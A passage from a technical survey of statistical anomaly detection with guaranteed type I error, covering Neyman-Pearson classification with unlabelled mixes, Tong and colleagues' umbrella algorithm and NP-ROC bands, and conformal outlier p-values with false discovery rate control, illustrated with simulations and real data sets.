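The right-hand side increases with L(x) whenever π is above zero, so both ratios rank cases in the same order. Class 0 is the same in both problems, so a 5% limit on type I error selects the same region in both. So a user can train any Neyman-Pearson method with the normal sample as class 0 and the unlabelled mix as class 1, without knowing π.

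The argument holds only if the mix contains some anomalies and they come from the same distribution as those the detector will face later. The labelled normal sample must also be free of anomalies and match the normal part of the mix.

In the narrow-band example, a single anomaly with a score of 1 looks normal, but many of them raise the density of the mix around 1. With 1% anomalies, the rise is small. The oracle's band holds 5% of normal cases and 5.65% of the mix. Among 1,000 unlabelled cases, about 57 would fall in the band, compared with 50 if there were no anomalies, and the standard deviation from chance alone is 7. Among 100,000 cases, about 5,650 would fall in the band instead of 5,000, a difference of more than nine standard deviations. The density of normal cases has to be known at least as accurately as the density of the mix.

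Blanchard and colleagues' general bound has the same dependence on π. Suppose a classifier's type I error is at most α + ε, and its type II error in the substitute problem exceeds the best possible by Δ. Then

excess type II error ≤ [Δ + (1 − π)ε]/π

With ε = 0, an excess of one percentage point in the substitute problem becomes at most two points in the real one if half the mix is anomalous, but up to 100 if only 1% is, so the bound then rules nothing out. Blanchard and colleagues apply the bound to minimising empirical error and get a relaxed limit. A strict method would still keep its strict limit, because that limit involves only normal cases.

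If the mix contains no anomalies, it has the same distribution as the normal cases, so the method can do no better than chance at separating the two. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add a small proportion of artificial points, drawn from a uniform distribution, to the mix. Without real anomalies, the classifier learns to separate normal cases from uniform ones, which is the low-density rule. If there are enough real anomalies, they outweigh the artificial points. The proportion of artificial points has to shrink as the sample grows, but shrinking it slowly strengthens the guarantee for a mix without anomalies and weakens the guarantee for a mix with them.

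They compared the approaches on 18 standard data sets, using kernel estimates throughout. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal case (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). These are five of the data sets:

| Data set | Low-density rule | Mix, 50% anomalies | Mix, 20% | Mix, 10% | Mix, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
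| Ionosphere | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Splice | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Waveform | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Heart | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Thyroid | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

On the ionosphere data, the low-density rule did much worse than guessing because the anomalies tend to lie where normal cases are dense. Training against the mix beat the low-density rule on 14 of the 18 data sets when 50% of the mix was anomalous, but on only seven when 10% was. The mixes were small, and at 10% some contained fewer than ten anomalies. Versions with added uniform points had the best average rank when 10% or 20% of the mix was anomalous.

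The low-density rule is therefore hard to beat when the mix is small and anomalies are few, although it is optimal only under an assumption that rarely holds exactly. The experiments do not test the type I limit, because the area under the curve averages over all possible limits.

The mix also gives information about how common anomalies are. If a detector flags 5% of normal cases and 15% of the mix, at least 10.5% of the mix must be anomalies, because even if the detector caught every anomaly, a smaller share could not raise the total to 15%. In general,

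π ≥ 1 − (share of the mix left unflagged)/(share of normal cases left unflagged)

With finite samples, Blanchard and colleagues subtract a margin for chance error and get a lower bound on π that holds with high probability for any distributions. They prove that no useful upper bound of this kind exists when the features are continuous, because anomalies can resemble normal cases so closely that no finite sample would reveal them. Without further assumptions, a user can therefore become confident that a mix contains anomalies, but never that it contains none.

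## Setting the threshold from ranked held-out scores

The last step of Zhao and colleagues' procedure sets a threshold from ranked held-out scores, and it works however the scores were produced. Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, turned this step into a method for any classifier that gives each case a numerical score, such as logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest. Their method, which they call an umbrella algorithm, keeps a strict limit on type I error and replaces the inequalities behind the earlier margins with an exact probability.

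### The algorithm

The user supplies a limit α, a tolerance δ and a training method. The algorithm then has five steps.

1. Split the class 0 sample at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on the first half together with all the class 1 cases.
3. Score the n cases in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ to T₍ₙ₎.
4. For each rank k, calculate v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), where the sum runs over j from k to n.
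5. Find the smallest k with v(k) ≤ δ, and flag a new case when its score is above T₍ₖ₎.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. v(k) is an upper bound on the violation rate and falls as k rises. The smallest acceptable rank gives the lowest acceptable threshold, which misses the fewest anomalies.

The scores need not be probabilities. For a random forest, the score can be the share of trees that vote for class 1. Users can also change the training data in the second step, for instance by duplicating cases from a rare class, because this leaves the held-out half untouched.

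Tong and colleagues distribute the algorithm in the R package nproc, which *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates the algorithm with a default of 10% for both α and δ.

### Where the bound comes from

Once training is finished, the score is a fixed function. Let q be the score that a fraction α of all normal cases exceed. In the running example, where α is 5%, q is 1.645. A threshold gives a type I error above α exactly when it is below q.

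The threshold T₍ₖ₎ is below q exactly when at least k of the n held-out scores are below q. Each held-out score falls below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number below q is binomial. It equals j with probability C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), and summing this from j = k to n gives v(k).

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, but it requires that the held-out cases were not used in training. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* that the bound fails if the same class 0 cases train the score and set the threshold, because their scores are then no longer independent.

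For continuous scores, v(k) is the exact violation rate. When scores tie, v(k) may be only an upper bound, because the chance that a normal case scores strictly below q can be less than 1 − α. The difference can be large, as with the three-grade detector from the first section, which gives 90% of normal cases the bottom grade and 2% the top one. With 100 held-out cases and α and δ both at 5%, the algorithm uses the 99th score as the threshold. The type I error exceeds 5% only if at least 99 of the 100 cases get the bottom grade. The probability of that is 0.03%, while v(99) is 3.7%.

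Ties can also cause missed detections. If two or more of the 100 cases get the top grade, the 99th score is the top grade, so no case can score above it and the detector flags nothing. This happens 60% of the time, even though flagging every top-grade case would have a type I error of only 2%. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and makes the bound exact again, but it also makes the decisions partly random.

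### How many held-out cases a limit needs

The safest available rank is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out score. Its violation rate is (1 − α)^n, the chance that every held-out score falls below q. If even this exceeds δ, the algorithm can't return a classifier. It therefore needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 held-out cases, since 0.95^59 is 4.8% and 0.95^58 is 5.1%. The table gives the minimum for other values of α and δ.

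| Limit α | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tong and colleagues swap two of these figures in both the preprint and the published paper, giving 45 for a 10% limit with a 5% tolerance and 29 for a 5% limit with a 10% tolerance. Using 29 in the second case would allow a violation rate of up to 23% instead of 10%. Wang and colleagues give the correct figure for that case, 45.

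Cutting the tolerance δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum number of held-out class 0 cases by about half, while cutting the limit α from 5% to 1% multiplies it by five. If the class 0 sample is split evenly between training and setting the threshold, its total size must be twice that minimum.

When the held-out sample is the minimum size, the algorithm allows no false alarms in it, so the classifier's type I error is usually well below α. The next table uses the running example, with α and δ both at 5%. The typical type II error is the type II error when the type I error is at its median.

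| Held-out normal cases | Rank of the threshold | False alarms allowed | Violation rate | Average type I error | Typical type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 61% |
| 92 | 92 | 0 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 93 | 92 | 1 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 54% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 38 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 9,537 | 463 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 37% |

With 1,000 held-out cases, the algorithm allows an empirical type I error of 3.8%, and with 10,000 it allows 4.63%. Scott's strict variant allows only 2.7% with 10,000 cases, and its type II error is 47%, compared with 36% for the oracle.

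More held-out data can make the classifier miss more anomalies. With 59 to 92 held-out cases, the algorithm sets the threshold at the highest score. That score tends to rise as the sample grows, so the share of anomalies missed rises from 61% to 67%. At 93 cases the algorithm can use the second-highest score, and the share missed falls to 54%. Someone with 92 held-out cases would do better to keep 59 for the threshold and move the other 33 into training, provided they decide this before looking at the scores.

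### Violation rates in simulations

Tong and colleagues compared the algorithm with a common way of reading a threshold off an ROC curve. They drew 1,000 training sets and 1,000 test sets, each with 1,000 cases, from the two bell curves of the running example. For each pair, they plotted an ROC curve from the test set and chose the classifier with the highest empirical type I error that did not exceed 5%. The population type I error was above 5% for 30.8% of these classifiers and above 6% for 8.7%. With thresholds from ranked held-out scores and a tolerance of 5%, the shares were 3.1% and 0.3%.

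The 3.1% agrees with the formula. Holding out half of the 500 class 0 cases gives 250 scores, from which the algorithm picks rank 244, and v(244) is 3.1%. The violation rate is below the 5% tolerance rather than equal to it because the next rank down, 243, would raise it to 6.5%.

A larger simulation in Tong and colleagues' supplement used three features, two ways of generating the data and six training methods. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained on 1,000 data sets with about 500 class 0 cases each. The average type I error was between 2.78% and 2.82% in all 12, close to the theoretical value of 2.79% for rank 244 of 250. Violation rates ranged from 2.0% to 3.6%. Type II errors varied far more, from 19% for linear discriminant analysis on bell-shaped data to 45% for random forests on data from a logistic model. As the derivation implies, the training method affects only how many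 anomalies the classifier misses.

The outcome of a single run also depends on the random split of the class 0 sample. To reduce this dependence, the algorithm can repeat the split M times, train a classifier on each split and flag a case when at least half of them flag it. In the same simulation, 15 splits cut the violation rate to at most 0.5% in every combination. For random forests on the bell-shaped data, average type II error fell from 26.0% to 24.8% and its standard deviation from 7.2 to 4.4 percentage points. For logistic regression on the same data, the average barely changed (19.2% to 19.1%), but the standard deviation fell from 4.6 to 3.3 points.

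The proof covers only a single split, so the support for the vote comes from these experiments. A general argument gives a much weaker guarantee. The vote raises a false alarm only when at least half of the classifiers do, so its type I error is at most twice their average. If every classifier were exactly at a 5% limit, the vote could in principle reach 10%. In the experiments, however, the vote was more cautious than the user asked, with a violation rate of 0.5% or less against a tolerance of 5%. A lower threshold would presumably have caught more anomalies at an acceptable violation rate, but there is no formula for how much lower it could be.

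### NP-ROC bands

Some users have no type I error limit in mind and want to compare the type II errors that different limits would give. An ordinary ROC curve plots empirical errors, so the classifier at its 5% point doesn't meet a 5% limit with high probability. Tong and colleagues propose the NP-ROC band, a plot whose horizontal axis is a type I error limit that the classifier meets with probability at least 1 − δ.

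To draw an NP-ROC band, the user splits class 1 as well as class 0, trains on the first halves and scores the second halves. Each rank k among the held-out class 0 scores gives a classifier, which the plot shows as a vertical line segment.

- The segment's horizontal position is the smallest α for which v(k) ≤ δ.
- Its lower and upper ends are bounds on the share of class 1 that the classifier catches, calculated from the held-out class 1 scores with the same binomial argument. Each bound fails with probability at most δ.

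Joining the ends of the segments with steps produces a band. In the running example with 250 held-out cases from each class and δ = 5%, rank 244 gives a segment at α = 4.7%. In a typical sample, this segment would run from about 47% to 58% of anomalies caught. The segment contains the true share with probability at least 90%. The lower edge of the band is a cautious estimate of the ROC curve.

A user can start from a limit and use the band to see what share of anomalies the classifier will probably catch, or start from the share needed and see what limit it requires. To compare two classifiers, the user looks for limits at which one classifier's band lies entirely above the other's.

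Tong and colleagues show both uses with a simulated data set of 1,000 cases and a δ of 10%. Both features are N(0,1) in class 0. In class 1, the first feature is N(1,1) and the second has mean 1 and variance 6. The bands show that the second feature is better for limits under 5%. They also suggest that the first feature needs a limit above 20% to miss at most half of class 1. Under the true distributions, a limit of 15.9% is enough, because a threshold of 1 on either feature has that type I error and misses exactly half of class 1. The ROC curves cross at this point, and the second feature is better at every lower limit, but the bands are too wide to establish this with 1,000 cases.

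Each bound holds with the stated probability for a single rank fixed in advance. The bounds don't all hold at once with that probability, so someone who looks at the whole band and then picks the most attractive limit no longer has exactly that guarantee. Setting the final threshold on fresh class 0 cases would restore it.

### Forecasting mass killings

The first real data set comes from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities worldwide. Tong and colleagues used 32 predictors, such as infant mortality, regime type and recent coup attempts, to forecast whether a state-led mass killing would begin in the following year. Of 6,365 observations (6,364 in their methods section), only 60 preceded a mass killing. They labeled these 60 observations class 0, so a type I error is a missed mass killing and a type II error is a false warning. This reverses the anomaly detection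 convention.

In bands drawn with a δ of 10%, random forests did better than penalised logistic regression and support vector machines over a wide range of type I error limits. Political scientists who wanted a type II error of at most 40% could read a limit of 21% off the band. Choosing the limit that maximises the height of the band's lower edge above the diagonal line for random guessing gave 24.9%.

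An even split leaves about 30 mass killings to set the threshold. Allowing 3 misses among the 30 bounds the miss rate at 21% with 90% confidence, and allowing 4 bounds it at 24.9%. Any limit between these two gives the same threshold as 21%. The lowest limit that 30 cases can support, with no misses allowed, is 7.4%, so the usual 5% limit is unattainable.

The same arithmetic shows how the band differs from an ordinary ROC curve. A classifier that missed 6 of 30 held-out mass killings would have an empirical type I error of 20% but a 90% bound of about 32%. Tong and colleagues' cross-validated curve pointed to a classifier with the same empirical error, so that 20% is not comparable to a limit of 21%, although the numbers are close.

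Even with the 21% limit, the forecast is hard to act on. With a type II error of 40%, the classifier would give a false warning for about 2,500 of the 6,305 observations without a mass killing. If it caught 79% of the mass killings, about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

### Neuroblastoma

The second study used 498 neuroblastoma samples with measurements of 43,827 genes. Class 0 was the 176 high-risk samples, so a type I error meant classing a high-risk patient as lower-risk. Tong and colleagues repeatedly trained on a random three quarters of the samples and tested on the rest, with α and δ both set to 10%. They compared three cut-offs: the classifier's default, one that gave a type I error of 10% on the training data, and the umbrella algorithm's. The table shows the average type I and type II errors on the test samples.

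| Training method | Default | Set on training data | Umbrella algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 9.4% / 3.8% | 20.5% / 1.3% | 4.5% / 6.5% |
| Random forest | 12.5% / 5.7% | 53.2% / 0.3% | 5.1% / 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.6% / 14.4% | 10.9% / 18.3% | 1.9% / 76.3% |

The need for held-out data is clearest with a random forest. The forest separates its own training cases almost perfectly, so a cut-off that misclassifies 10% of the high-risk training samples is far too low for new patients and misclassifies 53% of them.

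The type II error under the limit depends on the score. For logistic regression, the algorithm roughly halved the type I error and raised the type II error by less than three points. For naive Bayes, it classed 76% of lower-risk patients as high-risk. Ties may partly explain this, since naive Bayes with tens of thousands of features tends to produce many probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The bands gave a similar ranking, with logistic regression above naive Bayes at most limits and neither logistic regression nor random forests clearly better than the other.

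The type I error exceeded 10% on 7% of the test sets for logistic regression, 11% for random forests and 4% for naive Bayes. The 11% is not evidence that the guarantee failed, because each test set has only about 44 high-risk samples. A classifier with a population type I error of 6% would misclassify five or more of them, and so exceed 10%, about 12% of the time. The results can't confirm the guarantee either, because the repeated splits reuse the same 498 samples.

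### What splitting costs

In medicine, class 0 is often the smaller class, and it can have too few cases to meet the algorithm's minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer data set with 150 cases of adenocarcinoma and 31 of mesothelioma. With mesothelioma as class 0 and α and δ at 5%, the algorithm needs 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, almost twice as many as the data set contains. Using all 31 to set the threshold would leave none for training and still give a violation rate of 20%.

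Wang and colleagues simulated a less extreme setting, with 50 cases in each class, three features, a 5% limit and a 10% tolerance. The default split holds out 25 cases, but this limit and tolerance require at least 45. When they held out 45 and trained on the other five, the classifier missed 61% of class 1 on average. A classifier that needs no split but assumes bell-shaped features missed 45%, and the oracle for these distributions misses 33%.

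Most of the missed class 1 cases are due to the threshold. Even with a perfect scoring function, a threshold set at the highest of 45 held-out class 0 scores would typically miss 53% of class 1 cases. Training on only five class 0 cases adds about eight percentage points. So a better training method would have helped little compared with more class 0 data.

When the sample is large enough to allow more than one split, the best split depends on the data. More training cases improve the score, and more held-out cases allow a threshold closer to q. Tong, Feng and Li used equal halves and left the best split as an open question. Tong, Xia and colleagues chose the split by cross-validation. For each training share from 10% to 90% of class 0, they built the whole classifier on most of the class 1 data and measured its type II error on the rest, then adopted the share with the lowest average error.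 The nproc package includes this method as an option.

The option weakens the guarantee, as does picking the best of several training runs. Tong, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a new share for every sample does not keep the violation rate under δ. They instead choose the share on one sample and keep it fixed for all others. This preserves the guarantee for later samples, but most users have only one sample. Those users could choose the share from past data or from a subset that they then discard.

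For samples below the minimum, the same paper offers a threshold that assumes both classes are normally distributed with the same covariances. Any weighted sum of the features is then also normal within each class, and its mean and spread determine q. The method puts a cautious upper bound on each and works with any sample larger than a handful of cases. With many features, this caution can make the classifier miss many more class 1 cases. In a simulation with 2,000 features, 300 cases per class and α and δ at 10%, the method never exceeded the type I error limit in 1,000 repetitions but missed 82% of class 1. With the same score, the umbrella algorithm exceeded the limit 7.3% of the time and missed 25%.

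### Type II error and dependent data

The algorithm finds the lowest threshold that its rule allows for a given score, but it does not guarantee that the score is good. Tong and colleagues accept this because no procedure can guarantee a type II error close to the oracle's without assumptions about the distributions, and because users disagree about which training method suits their data.

With assumptions, a bound is possible. Tong, Xia and colleagues prove one for a linear classifier that uses only a few of the available features, again when both classes follow bell curves with the same covariances. Leaving out constants and a negligible term, the excess type II error is at most

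n^(−1/4) + s² ln d / √N

where n is the number of held-out class 0 cases, s the number of useful features, d the total number of features and N the number of training cases. The bound also needs a version of Tong's detection condition, which they could derive from simpler assumptions only when s is at most 2.

The first term is probably pessimistic. The umbrella algorithm's rank has no explicit formula, so the proof uses the more cautious rank from Zhao and colleagues' procedure. With 2,000 held-out cases and α and δ at 5%, that rank allows 63 false alarms, while the umbrella algorithm allows 83. In the running example, raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the excess type II error from 4.7 to 1.4 percentage points. This is roughly a 1/√n rate; an n^(−1/4) rate would cut the excess by less than half.

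The cases in each class must also be independent draws from one distribution, which is a more serious restriction in practice. Machine readings often arrive in runs of nearly identical values. Suppose 1,000 held-out readings consist of 100 independent readings, each repeated ten times. The algorithm still picks the 962nd score, which is the fourth-highest of the 100 distinct values. The type I error exceeds 5% whenever three or fewer of the 100 values exceed q. This happens 26% of the time, compared with 4.4% for 1,000 independent readings.

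The same doubt applies to the mass-killing data, which follow countries over some 50 years. A country's regime type or infant mortality changes little from one year to the next, and a random split can put neighbouring years of one country in both halves. The held-out cases may therefore not be independent of each other or new to the classifier. Tong and colleagues name dependent data as a limitation and leave an extension to future work. Until such an extension exists, holding out whole countries or machines at least keeps all the data from each one in the same half, but the user then has to count countries or machines instead of individual readings when checking the minimum sample size.

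## Conformal tests for outliers

The umbrella algorithm gives each new case a yes-or-no answer at one type I error limit. A conformal test uses the same held-out scores to give the case a p-value, which a user can compare with any limit. It needs no anomalies, even for training, because the score can come from a one-class method trained only on normal cases. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) works out what these p-values guarantee for a single held-out sample and for many new cases at once.

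### The p-value and its average guarantee

Suppose there are n held-out normal cases and high scores suggest an anomaly. The conformal p-value of a new case is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 100 held-out cases score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/101, or 4.0%, so a user with a 5% limit flags the case.

This controls false alarms. If the new case is normal, its score and the n held-out scores come from the same source, so they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. If no scores tie, the new case is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Its p-value is at most α only if it ranks among the ℓ highest, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of that is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 100 held-out cases and a 5% limit, it is 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can only lower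 the probability of a false alarm.

This argument does not involve the anomalies, so they affect only how many the test catches. The held-out cases must be normal, although *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that stray anomalies among them usually make the test more conservative.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 19 held-out cases are enough for a 5% limit. The umbrella algorithm needs 59 with a 5% tolerance. The conformal test needs fewer because its guarantee holds on average over held-out samples. With 19 cases, the test's type I error exceeds 5% for 38% of samples.

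### What one calibration sample gives

The conformal literature calls the held-out sample the calibration sample. Once a user has drawn it, the threshold is fixed. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% level, the test flags every new case that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. The type I error of that threshold follows the Beta distribution described earlier, here Beta(5, 96), with a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The type I error exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration samples and 10% for about 2%.

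Bates and colleagues note that with n calibration cases and level α, the relative spread of the type I error is roughly 1/√(nα), so a test at the 1% level needs ten times as many cases as one at the 10% level for the same relative accuracy. Even with 1,600 cases, the type I error of a 1% test exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration samples.

### P-values that hold for the sample in hand

Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values to make them calibration-conditionally valid. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, a new normal case has at most a probability t of getting an adjusted p-value of t or less, for every t between 0 and 1.

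A user who cares about only one level can use a simpler, pointwise adjustment, which gives the umbrella algorithm's threshold. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% tolerance, the user flags a case at the 5% level only if its ordinary p-value is at most 2/101, instead of 5/101. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits Vovk (2012) and Duchi (2025) with two-parameter guarantees of this kind for conformal prediction.

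Covering every level requires a stronger bound. Let U₍ᵣ₎ be the population type I error of a threshold at the r-th highest calibration score. If scores are continuous, U₍₁₎ to U₍ₙ₎ are distributed like n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, sorted in increasing order. The adjustment has two steps.

1. Find increasing numbers b₁ to bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, U₍ᵣ₎ ≤ bᵣ for all r at once.
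2. Replace an ordinary p-value of r/(n + 1) with bᵣ.

Flagging every point whose adjusted p-value is at most t sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, where r is the largest rank with bᵣ ≤ t. If the bounds hold at all ranks, this rule's type I error, U₍ᵣ₎, is at most bᵣ and so at most t. That condition doesn't depend on t, so the user may choose the level after seeing the p-values.

Bates and colleagues compare four ways to choose the b's. Their examples use a δ of 10% and 1,000 calibration cases, so the smallest possible ordinary p-value is 0.1%.

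- The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 3.9 percentage points, to every p-value. It turns 0.1% into 4.0%. (The paper gives more than 10%, which would be right for 100 cases.)
- A generalised Simes inequality makes small adjustments to small p-values and large ones to p-values that nobody would flag anyway. It turns 0.1% into 0.46% and 2.5% into 3.8%.
- An asymptotic formula adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation of each U₍ᵣ₎. It turns 0.1% into about 0.4%, but its guarantee is only approximate in finite samples.
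- A Monte Carlo method takes the lower of the Simes and asymptotic curves at each point. It then uses simulated uniform samples to tune the asymptotic curve until the combination holds with probability 1 − δ.

The smallest p-value in the Simes version is 1 − δ^(2/n), which is at most α only if n/2 is at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). The minimum sample size is therefore twice the umbrella algorithm's, or 118 cases when α and δ are both 5%.

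The next table compares the guarantees in the running example at a 5% level, with a 5% tolerance for those that use one.

| Guarantee | Calibration cases | False alarms allowed among them | Chance that type I error exceeds 5% | Typical type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 100 | 4 | 44% | 37% |
| At one level | 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 55% |
| At all levels (Simes) | 100 | flags nothing | 0% | 100% |
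| On average | 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 36% |
| At one level | 1,000 | 38 | 4.4% | 41% |
| At all levels (Simes) | 1,000 | 31 | 0.2% | 44% |

At any single level, the simultaneous bound is more cautious than the user requested, because its 5% tolerance has to cover errors at every other level too. Even with unlimited calibration cases, the Simes version behaves like a test at about the 3.6% level and misses 42% of anomalies, compared with 36% for the oracle. The asymptotic and Monte Carlo versions approach the 5% level.

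In return, the user can choose a threshold after seeing the bounds and keep the guarantee. The NP-ROC band doesn't allow this, because its bounds hold only for a rank fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also turn the b's into a curve that bounds the type I error at every threshold on the raw score, so an engineer can look at the whole curve before choosing.

### Testing many cases against one sample

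A calibration sample that happens to contain few high scores gives every new case a smaller p-value. The p-values of two normal cases are therefore positively correlated, even if the cases are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration cases the correlation is exactly 1/(n + 2), which is below 0.01 when n is 100.

Small correlations add up over many cases. Suppose a detector with 100 calibration cases tests 1,000 normal cases at the 5% level. It raises 49.5 false alarms on average. The standard deviation would be about 7 if the p-values were independent, but it is about 22, mostly because all 1,000 cases share the same threshold, and setting it too low makes a false alarm more likely for every case.

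This dependence makes some standard tests invalid. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of a batch's p-values to judge whether the batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a batch three times the size of the calibration sample raises the test's false positive rate from 5% to 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration samples, the rate is at least 71.7%. They give a corrected version of the test. Calibration-conditional p-values also solve the problem, because p-values are independent once the calibration sample is fixed, and the adjustment makes them valid for that sample with probability 1 − δ.

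### False discovery rate

People who investigate alarms often care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of normal cases flagged. The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged cases that are normal (zero if none are flagged), and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its average. Unlike type I error, the FDR depends on how common anomalies are.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR. It sorts the p-values of m new cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the cases with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite the positive dependence between conformal p-values, the FDR is at most α times the share of normal cases, again on average over calibration samples. If the user applies the procedure to calibration-conditional p-values, the FDR given the calibration sample is at most α with probability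 at least 1 − δ.

An FDR limit can be much stricter than a type I limit of the same size. In the running example with 10% anomalies and a large batch, a 10% FDR limit puts the threshold at about 2.85, where the detector catches 20% of anomalies. With 1% anomalies, the threshold is about 4.1 and the detector catches fewer than 2%. The type I error is then about 0.002%, and a p-value that small requires more than 50,000 calibration cases.

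Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, show how the smallest possible p-value limits detection. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and a 10% FDR limit, the procedure flags either no cases or at least ten, because flagging k cases requires the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, to be at most 0.1 × k/1,000. If the batch contains ten anomalies that all outscore every normal case, the procedure catches them all. If it contains five, the procedure catches 3.1% of them on average, however good the score is.

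Adjusting the p-values raises the minimum number of flagged cases. The Simes adjustment with a δ of 10% multiplies a p-value by at most about six, whatever the sample size. With 1,000 calibration cases, it raises the minimum from ten to 46.

### What the experiments found

Bates and colleagues first simulated 100 users, each with 1,000 normal cases for training a one-class support vector machine and another 1,000 for calibration. Each user tested 100 batches of 1,000 cases, 10% of them anomalies, with a 10% FDR limit. Ordinary p-values kept the FDR under the limit on average, but for fewer than 90% of users. Adjusted p-values with a δ of 10% kept it under the limit for at least 90% of users but caught somewhat fewer anomalies.

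They then used an isolation forest, which scores a case by how few random splits separate it from the rest, on seven public data sets. They repeatedly divided the normal cases into training, calibration and test parts, with 1,119 to 2,000 cases for calibration. They set the FDR limit at 20% and used a variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that estimates the share of normal cases and relaxes the cut-off accordingly. The table shows the average share of anomalies caught and the 90th percentile of the FDR across these divisions, with Monte Carlo adjustment and a δ of 10%.

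| Data set | Caught, ordinary | Caught, adjusted | FDR, 90th percentile, ordinary | FDR, 90th percentile, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98% | 98% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 75% | 68% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 68% | 61% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 42% | 10% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% | 28.6% | 17.0% |

On the other two data sets, neither version caught more than about 1% of anomalies. The adjustment removed few detections where the isolation forest separated the classes well, but it removed most of them on the digits and mammography data. On the first three data sets, the 90th percentile of the type I error with ordinary p-values was only about three points above the limit, which many users would tolerate.

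Hennhöfer and Preisach found much larger losses of power with the Simes adjustment. In their simulation, normal scores followed N(0,1), anomalies followed N(3,1), and each batch had 50 anomalies among 1,000 cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% FDR limit, ordinary p-values caught 56% of anomalies on average, but the FDR exceeded 10% for 31% of calibration samples. Adjusted p-values with a δ of 10% reduced that share to at most 2% but caught only 0.1% of anomalies, because the minimum of 46 meant that nearly all 50 anomalies had to outscore every calibration case. With 5,000 calibration cases, the minimum falls to ten, and the adjusted p-values caught 48% of anomalies, compared with 61% for ordinary ones.

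They also tested three detectors on each of eight real data sets, with 2,000 calibration cases and batches of 100 that contained five anomalies. With ordinary p-values, the FDR exceeded 10% for a median of 37% of calibration samples. The adjustment reduced that share to at most 5% for every combination of detector and data set, but it also reduced the median share of anomalies caught from 10.3% to 0.7%. Only the detectors on the Shuttle data set kept at least half of their detections. Batches with so few anomalies are a hard case for the adjustment, but they are common in practice.

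### Attempts to tighten the bounds

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, replace inequalities with simulation. The joint distribution of the ranks of normal cases doesn't depend on the score, so they can simulate it with uniform random numbers. In each simulated sample, they record the largest gap between the empirical and expected distributions, relative to the gap's typical size at that point. The 1 − δ quantile of these gaps gives a bound for all levels that is valid in finite samples. For 1,000 calibration cases, the resulting b's are lower than those from the Simes inequality over a broad range, but similar to those from Bates and colleagues' Monte Carlo method. The comparison covers only the b's, not how many more anomalies a detector would catch.

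The FDR is an average, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be well above it. Song and colleagues also bound that share for all thresholds at once, so an analyst can lower the threshold after finding too few cases. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, the 90% bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. They acknowledge that the bound can be conservative at any single threshold.

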